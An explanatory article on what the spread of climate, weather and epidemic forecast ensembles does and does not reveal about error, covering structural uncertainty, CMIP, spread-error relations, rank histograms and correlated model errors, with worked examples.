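# How the spread of simulation ensembles informs decisions under structural uncertainty

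## What an ensemble of simulations is and what its spread measures

An ensemble is a set of computer simulations of the same system that differ in their starting state, parameter values or model design. Its spread is how much their results differ from one another, which scientists give as a standard deviation or a range. Weather forecasters adopted the method early, and climate scientists followed. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate research, now uses ensembles of many models as the standard way to present its projections.

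The spread of an ensemble measures uncertainty only about the things in which its simulations differ. People tend to take a wide spread to mean that scientists know little and a narrow one to mean that they know a lot, but if every simulation leaves out the same process, the spread won't show the omission. Anyone who has to act on an ensemble therefore needs to know what its simulations have in common as well as how much their results differ.

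### What a climate simulation computes

A global climate model divides the atmosphere and the ocean into grid cells and treats climate as a flow of heat, water vapour and other quantities between cells. The equations for these flows form the model's "dynamical core". Nobody can solve them by hand, so a supercomputer solves them in small time steps. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Climate Science*, in 2020 cells were typically about 150 km across, time steps were about 30 minutes, and simulating a century took weeks or months of computing. Each run also needs an initial condition, which is the state of the system at the start, and boundary conditions, which are external factors that drive the climate, such as the amounts of sunlight and greenhouse gas.

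A typical cloud is far smaller than a 150 km grid cell, so the model cannot represent it directly. Modellers instead use a parameterisation, a formula that estimates the net effect of all the clouds in a cell from quantities the grid does represent, such as temperature and humidity. Jebeile and Crucifix (2020) note in *Multi-model ensembles in climate science* that theory and laboratory measurements tightly constrain parameterisations of how radiation passes through air, while those of deep convection (the towering motion inside storm clouds) rest on quite simplified pictures of the process. Several formulas are often available for the same process, and each contains adjustable numbers, called parameters, whose best values are uncertain.

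### Four sources of uncertainty, three kinds of ensemble

Even a perfect model could not fully predict the future climate. Processes such as storms and ocean currents make temperature and rainfall vary without any outside influence, and because the system is chaotic, a tiny difference in the starting state leads to a different sequence of weather. This variation is called internal variability. Modellers sample it with an initial-condition ensemble, running one model many times and changing only the starting state slightly each time. More research will not remove internal variability, but a large enough ensemble measures its size, as Katzenberger, Pérez-Carrasquilla and colleagues (2026) explain in *Developing Guidelines for working with Multi-Model Ensembles in CMIP*.

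Parameter uncertainty is uncertainty about the adjustable numbers in a model whose equations stay fixed. Modellers study it with a perturbed-parameter ensemble, in which each run of the model uses a different combination of values. *The importance and future development of perturbed parameter ensembles* (Carslaw, Regayre and colleagues, 2025) surveys global climate studies that varied from 3 to more than 70 parameters. No computer could run every combination, so modellers run perhaps five to ten simulations per parameter, train a fast statistical stand-in called an emulator on the results, and use the emulator to estimate what millions of other combinations would have given.

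Structural uncertainty is uncertainty about a model's equations and the processes it represents. Researchers usually sample it with a multi-model ensemble, running differently built models under the same assumptions. But the models also use different parameter values, and each run has its own internal variability, so Carslaw and colleagues describe the ensemble's spread as an "unquantified mixture" of structural differences, parameter differences and internal variability.

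Future emissions are uncertain for a different reason: they depend on what people decide to do. Modellers fix an emissions scenario and compute what would follow from it. The result is a projection, a prediction conditional on the scenario. The spread of an ensemble under one scenario therefore excludes uncertainty about emissions, and a reader has to compare several scenarios to see it.

The relative size of these sources is partly unsettled. *Micro- and Macroparametric Uncertainty in Climate Change Prediction* (de Melo Viríssimo and Stainforth, 2025) found, in experiments with a low-dimensional model, that even small parameter uncertainty could produce standard deviations more than 2.5 to 3.5 times those of initial-condition ensembles. The evidence is mixed on how parameter uncertainty compares with structural uncertainty. Carslaw and colleagues cite work in which the parameter uncertainty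 of a single model was about as large as the spread of a multi-model ensemble. *Climate nonlinearities* compared several models of the climate's feedbacks with the global temperature record and found that structural uncertainty in projected temperature was much larger than parameter uncertainty. Such results depend on which parameters and structures the researchers varied, so neither result settles the question for climate models in general.

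### Measuring the spread

For N simulations with results x₁, x₂, … x_N and average x̄, the sample variance is

s² = [(x₁ − x̄)² + (x₂ − x̄)² + … + (x_N − x̄)²] / (N − 1)

and the standard deviation s is its square root. Every term is a distance between a simulation and the average of the simulations. The real climate does not appear in the formula.

A 5 to 95% model range excludes the lowest and highest 5 percent of the distribution of model results. With a very large ensemble, researchers can rank the results and read off the range. With a few dozen models, they usually fit a Normal distribution and take the middle 90 percent, from about 1.64 standard deviations below the average to 1.64 above. *Climate Science* (Parker 2024) describes how the IPCC did this in its Fifth Assessment Report, where the range for global warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100 under a moderately high emission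 scenario was 1.4 to 3.1 °C. This range describes model results, and concluding that the real climate has a 90 percent chance of falling within it requires a further assumption.

Researchers can also split the variance by source. A widely used method, proposed by Hawkins and Sutton in 2009, fits a smooth curve over time to each model's output. The variance between the curves of different models counts as model uncertainty, the remaining fluctuations around the curves count as internal variability, and the variance between the multi-model averages for different scenarios counts as scenario uncertainty. Later work replaced the fitted curve with the average of a large initial-condition ensemble for each model, which avoids assuming a shape for the curve. De Melo Viríssimo (2026), in *Is it possible to have confidence in climate information*, concludes from such studies that model uncertainty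 accounts for most of the uncertainty in climate projections. But "model uncertainty" here is a variance between models, so it measures their disagreement and doesn't include errors that all the models share.

### What structural uncertainty is

*Structural uncertainty through the lens of model building* (Baldissera Pacchetti, 2020) defines structural uncertainty as uncertainty about whether a model's mathematical structure accurately represents its target. A model's structure is the number and kind of its mathematical objects, such as variables and parameterisation schemes, and the relations between them.

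Taken strictly, this definition leaves little to be uncertain about, because we already know that every climate model simplifies and so no structure is simply true. Parker, a philosopher of science, avoids this problem by defining structural uncertainty as uncertainty about which structure would be adequate for a given purpose. In a passage that Jebeile and Crucifix quote, she writes that "adequacy (not perfection) is all that is really needed", and that the structures of today's models may well be adequate for some predictions. The same model might be adequate for predicting the rise in global temperature but not summer rainfall in one valley, so its structural uncertainty has to be assessed for a specific purpose.

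The definition also distinguishes structural uncertainty from structural error. Structural uncertainty means that the people who use the models do not know which structure would be adequate. Structural error is a property of the models themselves, so it can be present even when modellers feel quite sure of their structure.

Baldissera Pacchetti traces the uncertainty to particular steps in building a model. She takes three sources from Parker's earlier work: some processes have no well-established theory, others have to be simplified for theoretical or practical reasons, and no single parameterisation is best for the processes that need one. She then examines the justification for using a parameterisation, which is often an assumption of scale separation. This means that the small processes are so fast or so small that only their collective effect matters to the large ones.

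Her example is Arakawa and Schubert's 1974 scheme for cumulus clouds. It leaves out what happens inside each cloud, such as how humidity turns into raindrops, and represents only the vertical flow of moist air into and out of a whole group of clouds. It assumes that the clouds remove instability about as fast as their surroundings build it up. This holds if processes inside the clouds are fast compared with changes around them, and if the group is large enough for differences between individual clouds to average out. It is unclear whether observations show this difference in speed. The scheme also works only under certain atmospheric conditions, so a warming climate can make it less reliable.

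On this account, structural uncertainty is smaller where both a physical argument and observations support a parameterisation, and larger where modellers adopted it ad hoc. This gives a way to examine structure without comparing models. If every member of an ensemble assumed the same balance between clouds and their surroundings, comparing them would not test that assumption.

### CMIP, an ensemble of opportunity

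The most important multi-model ensemble in climate science comes from the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), which began in 1995 and collects standard runs from modelling centres around the world. One of its standard experiments abruptly doubles or quadruples the carbon dioxide in the model's atmosphere. Scientists use it to derive climate sensitivity, the long-run global warming that follows a doubling of carbon dioxide. Katzenberger and colleagues counted more than 84 models from at least 43 institutes in CMIP in April 2026. Counts depend on what qualifies as a separate model, since many centres maintain several versions built on the same foundation. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports 89 model versions from 35 groups for CMIP6, the project's sixth phase, in 2020.

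Although the ensemble contains many models, nobody selected them as a sample. It consists of whatever models exist, and any centre may contribute if its model meets the project's standards. Climate scientists call this an ensemble of opportunity. CMIP began as a way to compare models and find their faults, and scientists only later used it to quantify uncertainty.

The way an ensemble is assembled affects its spread. Each centre designs and tunes its model to give the best projections it can, so the ensemble is what Parker calls "a collection of best guesses". Hardly any centre has a reason to submit a plausible but extreme model, so the tails of the distribution are thinly sampled. Centres also share code and ideas, so the ensemble contains fewer independent models than its size suggests. These effects can make the spread too narrow, but Katzenberger and colleagues point out that it may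 also be too wide, if modellers make poor use of observations in tuning or if the models have large structural errors of different kinds.

Scientists can, at least in principle, design a proper sample of parameter values, because the possibilities are numbers that a computer can step through. For model structures, the possibilities are all the algorithms that somebody might write, and Parker calls the task of surveying them "truly mind-boggling". Scientists would first have to agree on a finite list of plausibly adequate structures, and then on what it means to sample that list systematically. There is no obvious way to do either, so they still use the ensemble of opportunity despite its well-known faults.

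### Five models with the same omission

Suppose five models estimate climate sensitivity at 2.6, 2.8, 3.0, 3.2 and 3.4 °C. The average is 3.0 °C. The squared distances from the average are 0.16, 0.04, 0, 0.04 and 0.16, which add up to 0.40. Dividing by N − 1 = 4 gives a variance of 0.10, so the standard deviation is about 0.32 °C. A bell curve fitted to these values has a 5 to 95% range of roughly 2.5 to 3.5 °C.

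Now suppose that all five models omit a feedback, a process that warming triggers and that causes more warming, and that this feedback adds 0.7 °C. The true value is then 3.7 °C, which is above every model's estimate and above the fitted range.

If the modellers include the feedback, the results become 3.3, 3.5, 3.7, 3.9 and 4.1 °C, and the standard deviation is still 0.32 °C. Adding the same amount to every result changes the average by that amount too, so each result's distance from the average stays the same. The spread therefore gave no indication of the 0.7 °C error that the feedback corrects.

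More models of the same kind would, in a way, make the problem worse, because the average would look more certain while still omitting the feedback. With five independent models, the standard error (the statistical uncertainty in the average itself) is about 0.14 °C. With a hundred, it would be about 0.03 °C, and the average would still be about 3.0 °C. Researchers could discover the omission by building a model that includes the feedback, finding an observation that the existing models cannot reproduce, or noticing that the process is missing.

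The example is simplified. A real feedback would interact with others and add a different amount to each model, so including it would probably change the spread somewhat. But nobody could work out the size of the missing 0.7 from the original spread of 0.32.

### What readers want to infer from spread

Inferring the likely error of an ensemble's average from its spread requires a track record. Weather forecasters have one because they can compare forecasts with the weather within days and check their reliability, meaning whether events occur as often as the stated probabilities imply. Nobody can do this for a projection of the 2090s, so the difference of about 0.3 °C among the five models doesn't establish that their average is probably wrong by about that much.

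Treating the share of models above a threshold as a probability assumes exchangeability, meaning that reality behaves statistically like one more member of the ensemble. Four of the five models exceed 2.7 °C, so the chance of exceeding 2.7 °C would be 80 percent. The same method would give the true value no chance of exceeding 3.5 °C, because none of the models does. A more cautious reader takes the five results only as outcomes that cannot yet be ruled out, and leaves open whether other outcomes are possible.

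Confidence in a result depends on how good the evidence behind the range is. Judging that requires information from outside the ensemble, such as how well scientists understand the processes involved, so a result that looks trustworthy because its spread is narrow may not be. The IPCC made an allowance of this sort when it gave the 1.4 to 3.1 °C range a probability of at least 66 percent, instead of the 90 percent that the fitted curve alone would have given. Parker sees this as a coarse way of taking the models' limitations into account, and notes that one could ask why the IPCC lowered the probability by one step on its likelihood scale and not by two.

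A city that sizes its flood barrier for a sensitivity of 3.5 °C, a little above the highest of the five models, has built for less than the true value. Whether it should have built higher depends on what another metre costs, how bad a flood would be and whether engineers can raise the barrier later. The standard deviation of the five models does not measure any of these factors.

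## When spread predicts error: forecasts that can be checked

Weather forecasters can compare an ensemble's spread with its errors over many forecasts and check whether its probabilities are reliable. If they are, it should rain on about 70 percent of the days given a 70 percent chance of rain. A single day cannot show whether the probabilities are reliable, because a 70 percent chance is compatible with either outcome.

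Exchangeability is a stronger condition. The N results of an ensemble are exchangeable with the real outcome if shuffling all N + 1 values leaves their joint probability distribution unchanged, so that nobody could pick out reality by its statistical behaviour. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are we misdiagnosing ensemble forecast reliability?*, break this into three requirements: over many forecasts, the members must have the same average as reality, vary as much as reality does, and correlate with reality as strongly as they correlate with one another. If the ensemble is exchangeable with reality and large enough, the share of members that predict an event is a reliable probability for it. Small ensembles tend to look overconfident even when they are exchangeable with reality.

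### The spread-error relation

Exchangeability has a consequence that forecasters can test. Suppose that for one forecast the N members and the real outcome y are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean μ and variance σ². The error of the ensemble mean x̄ is

x̄ − y = (x̄ − μ) − (y − μ)

Averaging N independent draws divides their variance by N, so x̄ varies around μ with variance σ²/N. The outcome y varies around μ with variance σ². The two deviations are independent, so their variances add:

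expected (x̄ − y)² = σ²/N + σ² = (1 + 1/N) σ²

The sample variance s², with N − 1 in its denominator, has the expected value σ². Therefore

expected (x̄ − y)² = (1 + 1/N) × expected s²

The equality holds on average over many forecasts, even if σ² differs from one forecast to the next. Roberts and Leutbecher (2024) give the relation in this form in *Unbiased evaluation and calibration of ensemble forecast anomalies*, and note that the factor becomes (N + 1)/(N − 1) if the sample variance is computed with a divisor of N instead of N − 1. Dirkson and Buehner point out that the result requires only exchangeability, not independent draws.

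With 50 members the factor is 1.02. With the five imaginary climate models of the previous section it is 1.2, so their variance of 0.10 implies an expected squared error of 0.12, or a typical error of about 0.35 °C. Their average was actually wrong by 0.7 °C. But if the five models and reality all came from one Normal distribution, the average would miss by at least that much, relative to the spread, about one time in nine. So one comparison isn't enough to tell a shared omission from bad luck.

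Many comparisons can. *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong* (2026), which applies the same test to ensembles of machine-learned river flow models, splits each member's error into a part b that all members share and a part that is its own. The shared part, like the 0.7 °C that the five models omit, leaves the spread unchanged but enters the error, and the relation becomes

expected (x̄ − y)² = b² + (1 + 1/N) σ²

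If the five models could make hundreds of forecasts of this kind, their squared error would average 0.49 + 0.12 = 0.61, about five times what their spread implies. Forecasters could then see that the spread understated the error and that the errors mostly had the same sign, which would point to a shared bias.

### Rank histograms, and what both tests can miss

A rank histogram is a second test of the same condition. For each forecast, forecasters sort the N members from lowest to highest, which creates N + 1 slots: one below the lowest member, one above the highest and one between each neighbouring pair. They note which slot the outcome falls into and count the results over many forecasts. If the outcome is exchangeable with the members, every slot is equally likely and the histogram is flat. With 50 members, each of the 51 slots should receive about 2 percent of outcomes, so the outcome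 should fall outside the ensemble about 4 percent of the time.

A U-shaped histogram means outcomes fell in the outermost slots too often, which forecasters usually take to mean the ensemble is too narrow. A dome-shaped one means the ensemble is too wide. A sloped one means the forecasts are biased, and they are too low if outcomes cluster in the highest slots.

A flat histogram doesn't prove reliability, according to *Interpretation of rank histograms for verifying ensemble forecasts*. Dirkson and Buehner cite Hamill's example of a forecasting system that is biased one way at some times, the other way at others, and too widely spread the rest of the time. The three faults offset one another in the histogram, so it looks flat.

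They also constructed a subtler failure, using 100,000 simulated forecasts with 50 members each. The members had the right average, but their variance over time was four times that of the real system. The authors chose the correlations so that the spread still matched the error, and the rank histogram was also flat. Yet whenever the ensemble mean was far from normal, the real value was among the least extreme members, so the ensemble predicted extreme events far too often. In a second experiment, the members varied too little over time. The ensemble again passed both tests, but it predicted extremes too rarely.

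Dirkson and Buehner argue that operational forecasts can plausibly behave like this, and that a centre that adjusts its ensemble only until spread equals error may make its forecasts worse. They propose checking the average, the variance and the correlations separately. An ensemble can have the right spread on average and still give someone preparing for a flood the wrong probabilities for the days that matter most.

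### How weather ensembles became wide enough

The best-known weather ensemble comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which began running it operationally in late 1992. Palmer (2018), in *The ECMWF Ensemble Prediction System*, describes how he and his colleagues built it. The British Met Office had begun using an ensemble for monthly forecasts in 1985. Its seven runs started from successive estimates of the atmosphere's state, 12 hours apart. ECMWF wanted at least 30 runs so that it could estimate the probability of rare events, but if that many starting states had been spaced 12 hours apart, the oldest would have been too out of date to be useful.

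Adding random noise to one starting state did not work either. The model smoothed out small-scale motion too strongly, so the noise died away when it should have grown. The team instead calculated singular vectors, the small disturbances that grow fastest over a set period, here about two days. These start out smaller than a weather system and grow to the size of one or larger. Each member starts from the best estimate of the atmosphere plus a combination of these disturbances.

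The spread of the first ensembles was still somewhat too small by day 7 outside the tropics, and much too small by day 3 within them. Enlarging the initial disturbances enough to correct the spread on day 7 would have made it too large in the first days. The ensembles were therefore missing some source of uncertainty other than the starting state. Every member used the same model, so the spread did not include uncertainty about the model itself.

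ECMWF's remedy, introduced in October 1998, was to perturb the model's physics at random. At each step, parameterisations of clouds, radiation, turbulence and similar processes together produce a tendency, the rate at which they change the temperature, humidity and wind in a column of air. The scheme multiplies this tendency by 1 + r, where r is a random number. If the parameterisations would warm the air by 2 °C a day and r is 0.3, that member warms it by 2.6 °C a day. *Stochastic representations of model uncertainties at ECMWF* (Leutbecher, Lock and colleagues, 2017) describes the version in use at the time, in which r varies smoothly over distances of 500 to 2,000 km and periods of six hours to 30 days, with a total standard deviation of about 0.55. The scheme keeps r between −1 and 1 so that it never turns warming into cooling.

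To measure the effect, Leutbecher and colleagues ran 46 forecasts with and without the random physics. For winds high in the atmosphere, the random physics increased the spread by up to about 20 percent in the tropics and by less than 10 percent elsewhere. It also reduced the error of the ensemble mean by about 10 percent in the tropics. Noise alone can widen an ensemble, but it would not normally make the mean more accurate.

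Still, the scheme is a crude description of how the model is wrong. It assumes that the error is proportional to the total tendency, so where large warming and cooling effects cancel out, it assumes almost no error. It also treats the cooling of clear air at night, which the model calculates fairly well, as just as uncertain as the heating inside a thunderstorm. Palmer prefers it to perturbing individual parameters, which he thinks would leave the ensemble too narrow because the formulas stay fixed. The forecasters could repair the spread without finding the structural error, because they could see how large the errors were and adjust the size of the random numbers to match.

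The repair worked better for some ensembles than for others. According to Palmer, ECMWF's spread in 2016 closely matched its error for a standard measure of pressure patterns in the northern hemisphere, but the ensembles of the Met Office and the US weather service were still too narrow. He also cites a 20-member ensemble of short-range storm forecasts that was far too narrow even though it combined several models.

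Forecasters correct what remains with statistics. They compare past forecasts with the weather that followed and fit a formula that turns the ensemble's output into a probability distribution. A simple version for temperature is

temperature ~ Normal(mean = α + βm, standard deviation = γ + δs)

where m is the ensemble mean and s its standard deviation. The constants α and β remove the average bias and rescale the forecast's swings, and γ and δ set the width of the distribution to fit the errors of the past.

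Comparing spread with error over past forecasts only works if those forecasts came from much the same model. Forecasting centres keep upgrading their models, so they run the current one on the same calendar dates in earlier years to produce "reforecasts". Even so, the number of cases can be small. Roberts and Leutbecher found that with five years of reforecasts, the ratio of spread to error could shift by 12 percent in either direction depending only on how one calculates departures from normal weather.

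### How much today's spread adds

Everything so far concerns averages over many forecasts, but a user may also hope that a narrow ensemble this morning means a small error this week. This hope has a physical basis, because small errors grow faster in some weather patterns than in others. Palmer's example of fast growth is the storm that hit southern England in October 1987, which forecasters missed even hours ahead.

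But spread can predict the size of an error only loosely. Whitaker and Loughe (1998), in *The relationship between ensemble spread and ensemble mean skill*, showed that spread and error need not be highly correlated even in a perfect ensemble. The spread describes the width of a distribution, and the error is one draw from it, so a very uncertain forecast can turn out almost exactly right by luck. *A probabilistic approach to forecast the uncertainty with ensemble spread* makes the same point about perfectly reliable forecasts.

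The paper concludes that a forecast of the error's size should itself be probabilistic. Whitaker and Loughe expect the spread to be most useful where it varies a lot from day to day, and on days when it is unusually large or small.

Jewson, in *Comparing the ensemble mean and the ensemble standard deviation as inputs*, measured the benefit at London's Heathrow airport. He fitted several versions of the formula above to ECMWF's 51-member forecasts of daily temperature there for 2002. The versions used either the ensemble mean or a single member, and their width either depended on that day's spread or stayed constant. He scored each version by the probability it had given to the temperatures that occurred.

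Using the ensemble mean instead of a single member made a six-day forecast about as good as a four-day forecast from a single member. Using the day's spread helped very little. By Jewson's measure, the mean was about four times as useful as the spread at the shortest lead times and roughly 100 times as useful at the longest. He also fitted and scored the formulas on the same data, which makes them look more accurate than they are, and an earlier test on separate data found no detectable benefit from the spread.

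One station and one year are weak evidence for a general rule, as Jewson acknowledges. In 2004 other researchers showed that a similar formula could beat one with constant width, though the gain depends on the forecasting system, the variable and the lead time. A score averaged over a year may also undervalue spread if spread is mainly useful for flagging a few exceptional days. *Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) examined temperature forecasts for the western United States and flow forecasts for the Brahmaputra river. It found that statistical correction could make the spread as reliable as a perfect ensemble's, but that doing so lost information in the spread's day-to-day changes.

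So even in this favourable case, forecasters estimate the size of their errors mostly from the record of past errors. Today's spread refines that estimate, sometimes only slightly.

### COVID-19: quick outcomes, unstable conditions

Epidemic forecasts can also be checked soon after they are made, but people change their behaviour and the virus evolves during the forecast period. The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub started collecting forecasts of deaths in April 2020 and gathered tens of millions of predictions from more than 80 research groups, according to *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* by Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022). From July 2020 it also collected case forecasts for the whole country, every state and all 3,143 counties.

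Cramer and colleagues compared forecasts of reported deaths over the first year and a half of the pandemic. Accuracy varied widely between models and between forecasts from the same model. An ensemble that combined all eligible models was more consistent and outperformed every model that contributed to it, which is good evidence for combining models. Forecasters check separately whether the stated ranges were wide enough by measuring coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a range. A 95% interval should cover 95% of outcomes.

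*Joint COVID-19 and influenza-like illness forecasts in the United States* reports results for a model that uses internet search data. Across the states, the model's 95% intervals covered 91 percent of outcomes one week ahead and 89 percent two weeks ahead, which the paper describes as slight overconfidence. Outcomes fell outside the intervals 9 and 11 percent of the time, about twice the stated 5 percent. The model's performance worsened at longer horizons.

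A plausible reason for this decline is that reported cases help more in forecasting next week's deaths than deaths two months ahead. An infection usually appears in case reports sooner than in death reports, as *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021* explains. Deaths two months ahead depend largely on infections that have not yet happened, which in turn depend on what people, governments and the virus do in the meantime.

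Turning points are difficult for a related reason. If most models extend the recent trend, they will forecast too many deaths just after a peak and too few at the start of a new wave. The models would then agree and still be wrong, and because the error would appear in many states at once, fifty states would not be fifty independent tests. Average coverage can hide these errors. Intervals that contain every outcome in nine calm weeks and none in the tenth have 90 percent coverage, but hospitals may have needed the warning in that tenth week.

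A separate group of modellers set up the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub in December 2020 to project further ahead. The workshop report *Redefining pandemic preparedness* describes projections of three to 24 months. Each scenario usually combined assumptions about two things, such as the vaccination rate and the arrival of a new variant, and every model had to give probabilities under the same assumptions.

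This makes the record harder to interpret. If a projection assumes that no new variant will arrive, but one does and hospital admissions exceed the projected range, the error may lie in the assumption rather than the model. Any evaluation of the hub, such as Howerton, Contamin and colleagues' (2023) *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response*, has to separate these two sources of error. Only scenarios whose assumptions stayed close to events test the models directly.

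Some of the projections were also not meant as forecasts. *Scenario Design for Infectious Disease Projections* lists forecasting as one of six purposes for scenarios. Another is decision making, where officials might want to know how many admissions a booster campaign would prevent. That number is the difference between admissions with the campaign and admissions without it. Only one of the two can be observed, so the difference can't be checked directly, even when outcomes are known quickly.

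### What a projection for 2100 lacks

Weather forecasters could calibrate their ensembles because they had many comparable cases, quick outcomes and fairly stable conditions. ECMWF has issued 51-member forecasts twice a day since March 2003 (*Wind and Wave Extremes over the World Oceans from Very Large Ensembles*, 2014), which is more than 700 forecasts a year. If the spread is too small, forecasters find out soon enough to correct it. Next winter's storms will have much the same statistics as last winter's, so a correction that fits past forecasts should roughly fit future ones.

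Seasonal forecasts provide fewer chances to compare spread with error. ECMWF's 2011 seasonal system had 51 members but issued a forecast only once a month, for the following seven months, according to *On the reliability of Seasonal Climate Forecasts* (2013). Palmer reports that many seasonal rainfall forecasts are far from reliable, and that the evidence points to model error that the ensembles fail to represent. He therefore urges caution about regional rainfall projections under climate change, for which the same models are run much further ahead.

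A projection for 2100 can be checked against only one outcome, which will come after the decisions that depend on it. Thousands of grid cells do not provide thousands of independent tests, because an error in the models' response to carbon dioxide would affect most of the cells together. A correction fitted to the past century's climate also assumes that the models' errors will stay the same as the climate warms, but a cloud scheme that works today may work less well in a warmer climate.

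Short-term forecasts still provide a partial test of climate models. Clouds and rain matter to both weekly weather and long-term climate, so if a model gets them wrong over a week, there is reason to doubt its projections for the 2090s. Accurate weekly forecasts don't show that a model handles slow processes such as the melting of ice sheets correctly, because these barely affect the weather over a week. Scientists can also compare climate models with the warming observed so far, but that is a single record, and modellers already knew much of it when they built their models.

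## Shared error and what agreement among models shows

Climate scientists cannot measure the errors of projections for 2100, so they must assume how the models' errors are related before they can infer anything from the spread. *Understanding and Interpreting Climate Model Ensembles* (Annan and Hargreaves, 2011) compares two assumptions they have used. Under the truth-centred assumption, each model is drawn from a distribution centred on the truth, so its result is the truth plus an error of its own. Under the statistically indistinguishable assumption, reality is like another draw from the same distribution as the models, which is the exchangeability that weather forecasters test.

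The choice matters most when there are many models. If each model has its own independent error, the errors cancel in the average, so with enough models the average would be almost exactly right. If reality is instead one more draw from the same distribution as the models, it will typically lie about as far from the average as a single model does, however many models there are.

Statisticians have built projection methods on the truth-centred reading. *On constraining projections of future climate using observations and simulations from multiple climate models* (2017) describes one that Tebaldi and others proposed in 2005. It treats model m's simulation of today's climate as

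X_m ~ Normal(Y, λ_m²)

where Y is the real climate and λ_m is how far that model tends to stray from it. The model's future climate then varies around the real future climate plus a fraction of the model's error today. The formulas have no term for an error that all the models will make in the future. As the 2017 paper points out, the method also ignores the models' internal variability and the uncertainty of the observations.

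### What correlation does to the average

Suppose that the models' errors are zero on average, that each has variance σ², and that any two of them have correlation ρ. If ρ is positive, we can split the error of model i into two parts:

error of model i = c + d_i

Here c is the same for every model and has variance ρσ², while d_i belongs to model i alone and has variance (1 − ρ)σ². Averaging N models divides the variance of the individual parts by N but leaves c untouched, so

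error variance of the average = σ² (ρ + (1 − ρ)/N)

The shared part leaves the spread unchanged, so only the individual parts contribute to it:

expected sample variance = σ² (1 − ρ)

A higher correlation therefore makes the average less accurate and the spread narrower at the same time.

If 30 models have a spread (standard deviation) of 1 and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the sample variance of 1 is half the error variance σ², so σ² is 2. Ignoring the correlation gives a standard error of 1/√30, or 0.18, for the models' average. The typical error of that average is actually √(2 × (0.5 + 0.5/30)), or 1.02, more than five times as large. Another 30 models would reduce the naive figure to 0.13 but the correct one only to 1.01.

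We can express the same loss as an effective number of models, meaning the number of independent models whose average would be equally accurate:

effective number = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For the 30 models, the effective number is 30/15.5, or about 1.9. As N grows, the effective number approaches 1/ρ, so with a correlation of 0.5, an ensemble of any size is equivalent to at most two independent models. The table gives the results for 30 models with a spread of 1.

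| Correlation of errors (ρ) | Effective number of models | Typical error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 0.18 |
| 0.25 | 3.6 | 0.61 |
| 0.5 | 1.9 | 1.02 |
| 0.75 | 1.3 | 1.74 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 3.01 |

The top row corresponds to the truth-centred reading, in which errors are independent. The row for ρ = 0.5 corresponds to exchangeability. To see why, suppose that the models x_i and reality y are all independent draws with variance τ². The error of model i is x_i − y, which has variance τ² + τ² = 2τ². Any two models' errors both contain y, so their covariance is τ² and their correlation is τ²/(2τ²) = 0.5. Setting ρ = 0.5 in the formulas above also gives the spread-error relation for weather ensembles.

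So errors can have a correlation of 0.5 even if the models have no code, data or ideas in common, because everyone compares them with the same reality. Shared mistakes raise the correlation further. In the earlier example of five models that omit a feedback, the average was wrong by 0.7 °C with a spread of 0.32 °C, and an error of that size would be typical only if ρ were a little over 0.8. But we cannot infer ρ from the spread alone, since every row of the table has the same spread.

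### Widening a projection for the United Kingdom

Jewson and Hawkins (2018), in *CMIP3 ensemble spread, model similarity, and climate prediction uncertainty*, used this kind of reasoning to widen a real projection. They took the annual mean temperature of the UK in 15 models from CMIP3, the project's third phase, under one emissions scenario. They treated the 15 results as draws from the distribution of possible future temperatures, but as draws that resemble one another, with the same correlation r between every pair. The maximum likelihood estimate of the distribution's variance (the value that makes the observed results most probable) is then

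variance = [(x₁ − x̄)² + … + (x_n − x̄)²] / (n(1 − r))

With r = 0, this is the ordinary estimate. They also tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, which multiply the standard deviation by 1.15, 1.41 and 2. They say the right value might even be 0.99, which would multiply it by 10.

In a second version, Jewson and Hawkins widened only the differences between models and left internal variability unchanged, because there is no reason to expect one model's random fluctuations to match another's. This gave a narrower range for the same r.

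Jewson and Hawkins use r to measure how alike the models are as draws from the possible futures, so r = 0 already corresponds to exchangeability. If reality is a separate draw from the same distribution, the ρ in the table equals (1 + r)/2. An r of 0.5 then gives a ρ of 0.75, and with many models the typical error of the average is about 1.73 times the spread. For the same r, they multiply the spread by only 1.41, because they centre their range on the ensemble average without adding the uncertainty about where the centre should be. On their own assumptions, the range should be somewhat wider.

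Choosing r is a larger problem. Jewson and Hawkins say they have no real idea what it should be and consider it "effectively impossible" to estimate from the evidence they had. They concede that they have replaced an arbitrary widening of the spread with an arbitrary correlation. They recommend a proper test of prediction, in which modellers would tune each model using data only up to 1980, then only up to 1985, and so on to 2005, and run each version forward to 2010. This would give four cases for forecasts 15 years ahead, so the estimated correlations would be very rough, but they would at least come from data that the modellers hadn't used for tuning.

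None of this is a reason to expect the models to be too warm rather than too cold. Jewson and Hawkins don't doubt that temperatures will rise, but they are unsure how far the real rise could be from the ensemble average.

### How much the models have in common

Nobody can yet measure the correlation that matters, but there is plenty of evidence that the models are related. Centres reuse components that work well. Katzenberger and colleagues give the example of McICA, which calculates how radiation passes through a cloudy atmosphere and is used in three American models and in Canadian, British and Norwegian ones. The NEMO ocean model, developed in France, is part of both the British HadGEM3 and EC-Earth, which Jebeile and Crucifix describe as a combination of French, Belgian and European components.

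Today's climate models also descend from a few early models of the atmosphere. Katzenberger and colleagues show this with a family tree that Kuma and others drew in 2023. Some models are very closely related, such as the high- and low-resolution versions of one German centre's model, and the versions of EC-Earth with and without interactive vegetation. If every version counts equally, a centre that submits four versions has four times the influence of a centre that submits one, so some researchers give near-duplicates less weight.

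Models can share code without sharing an error. If several models use the same accurate radiation scheme, they will agree because they are right. Sharing a storm-cloud scheme is probably more dangerous, because such schemes have weaker support from theory and measurement. Two teams can also make the same mistake in separately written code, because they learned from the same textbooks or because no computer can yet resolve the process they are modeling.

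Researchers therefore also compare the models' output to see whether they make similar errors when simulating past climate. According to Parker, these studies suggest that the effective number of models may be only about a dozen. "Effective number" has several definitions, and Katzenberger and colleagues report that scientists have no agreed definition of independence either. It seems best to take the dozen as a count of models that differ appreciably from one another. The calculation above instead counts independent draws around the truth, and exchangeability alone limits that count to two. For 30 models to be equivalent to a dozen such draws, the correlation of their errors would have to be about 0.05, far below the 0.5 that exchangeability implies.

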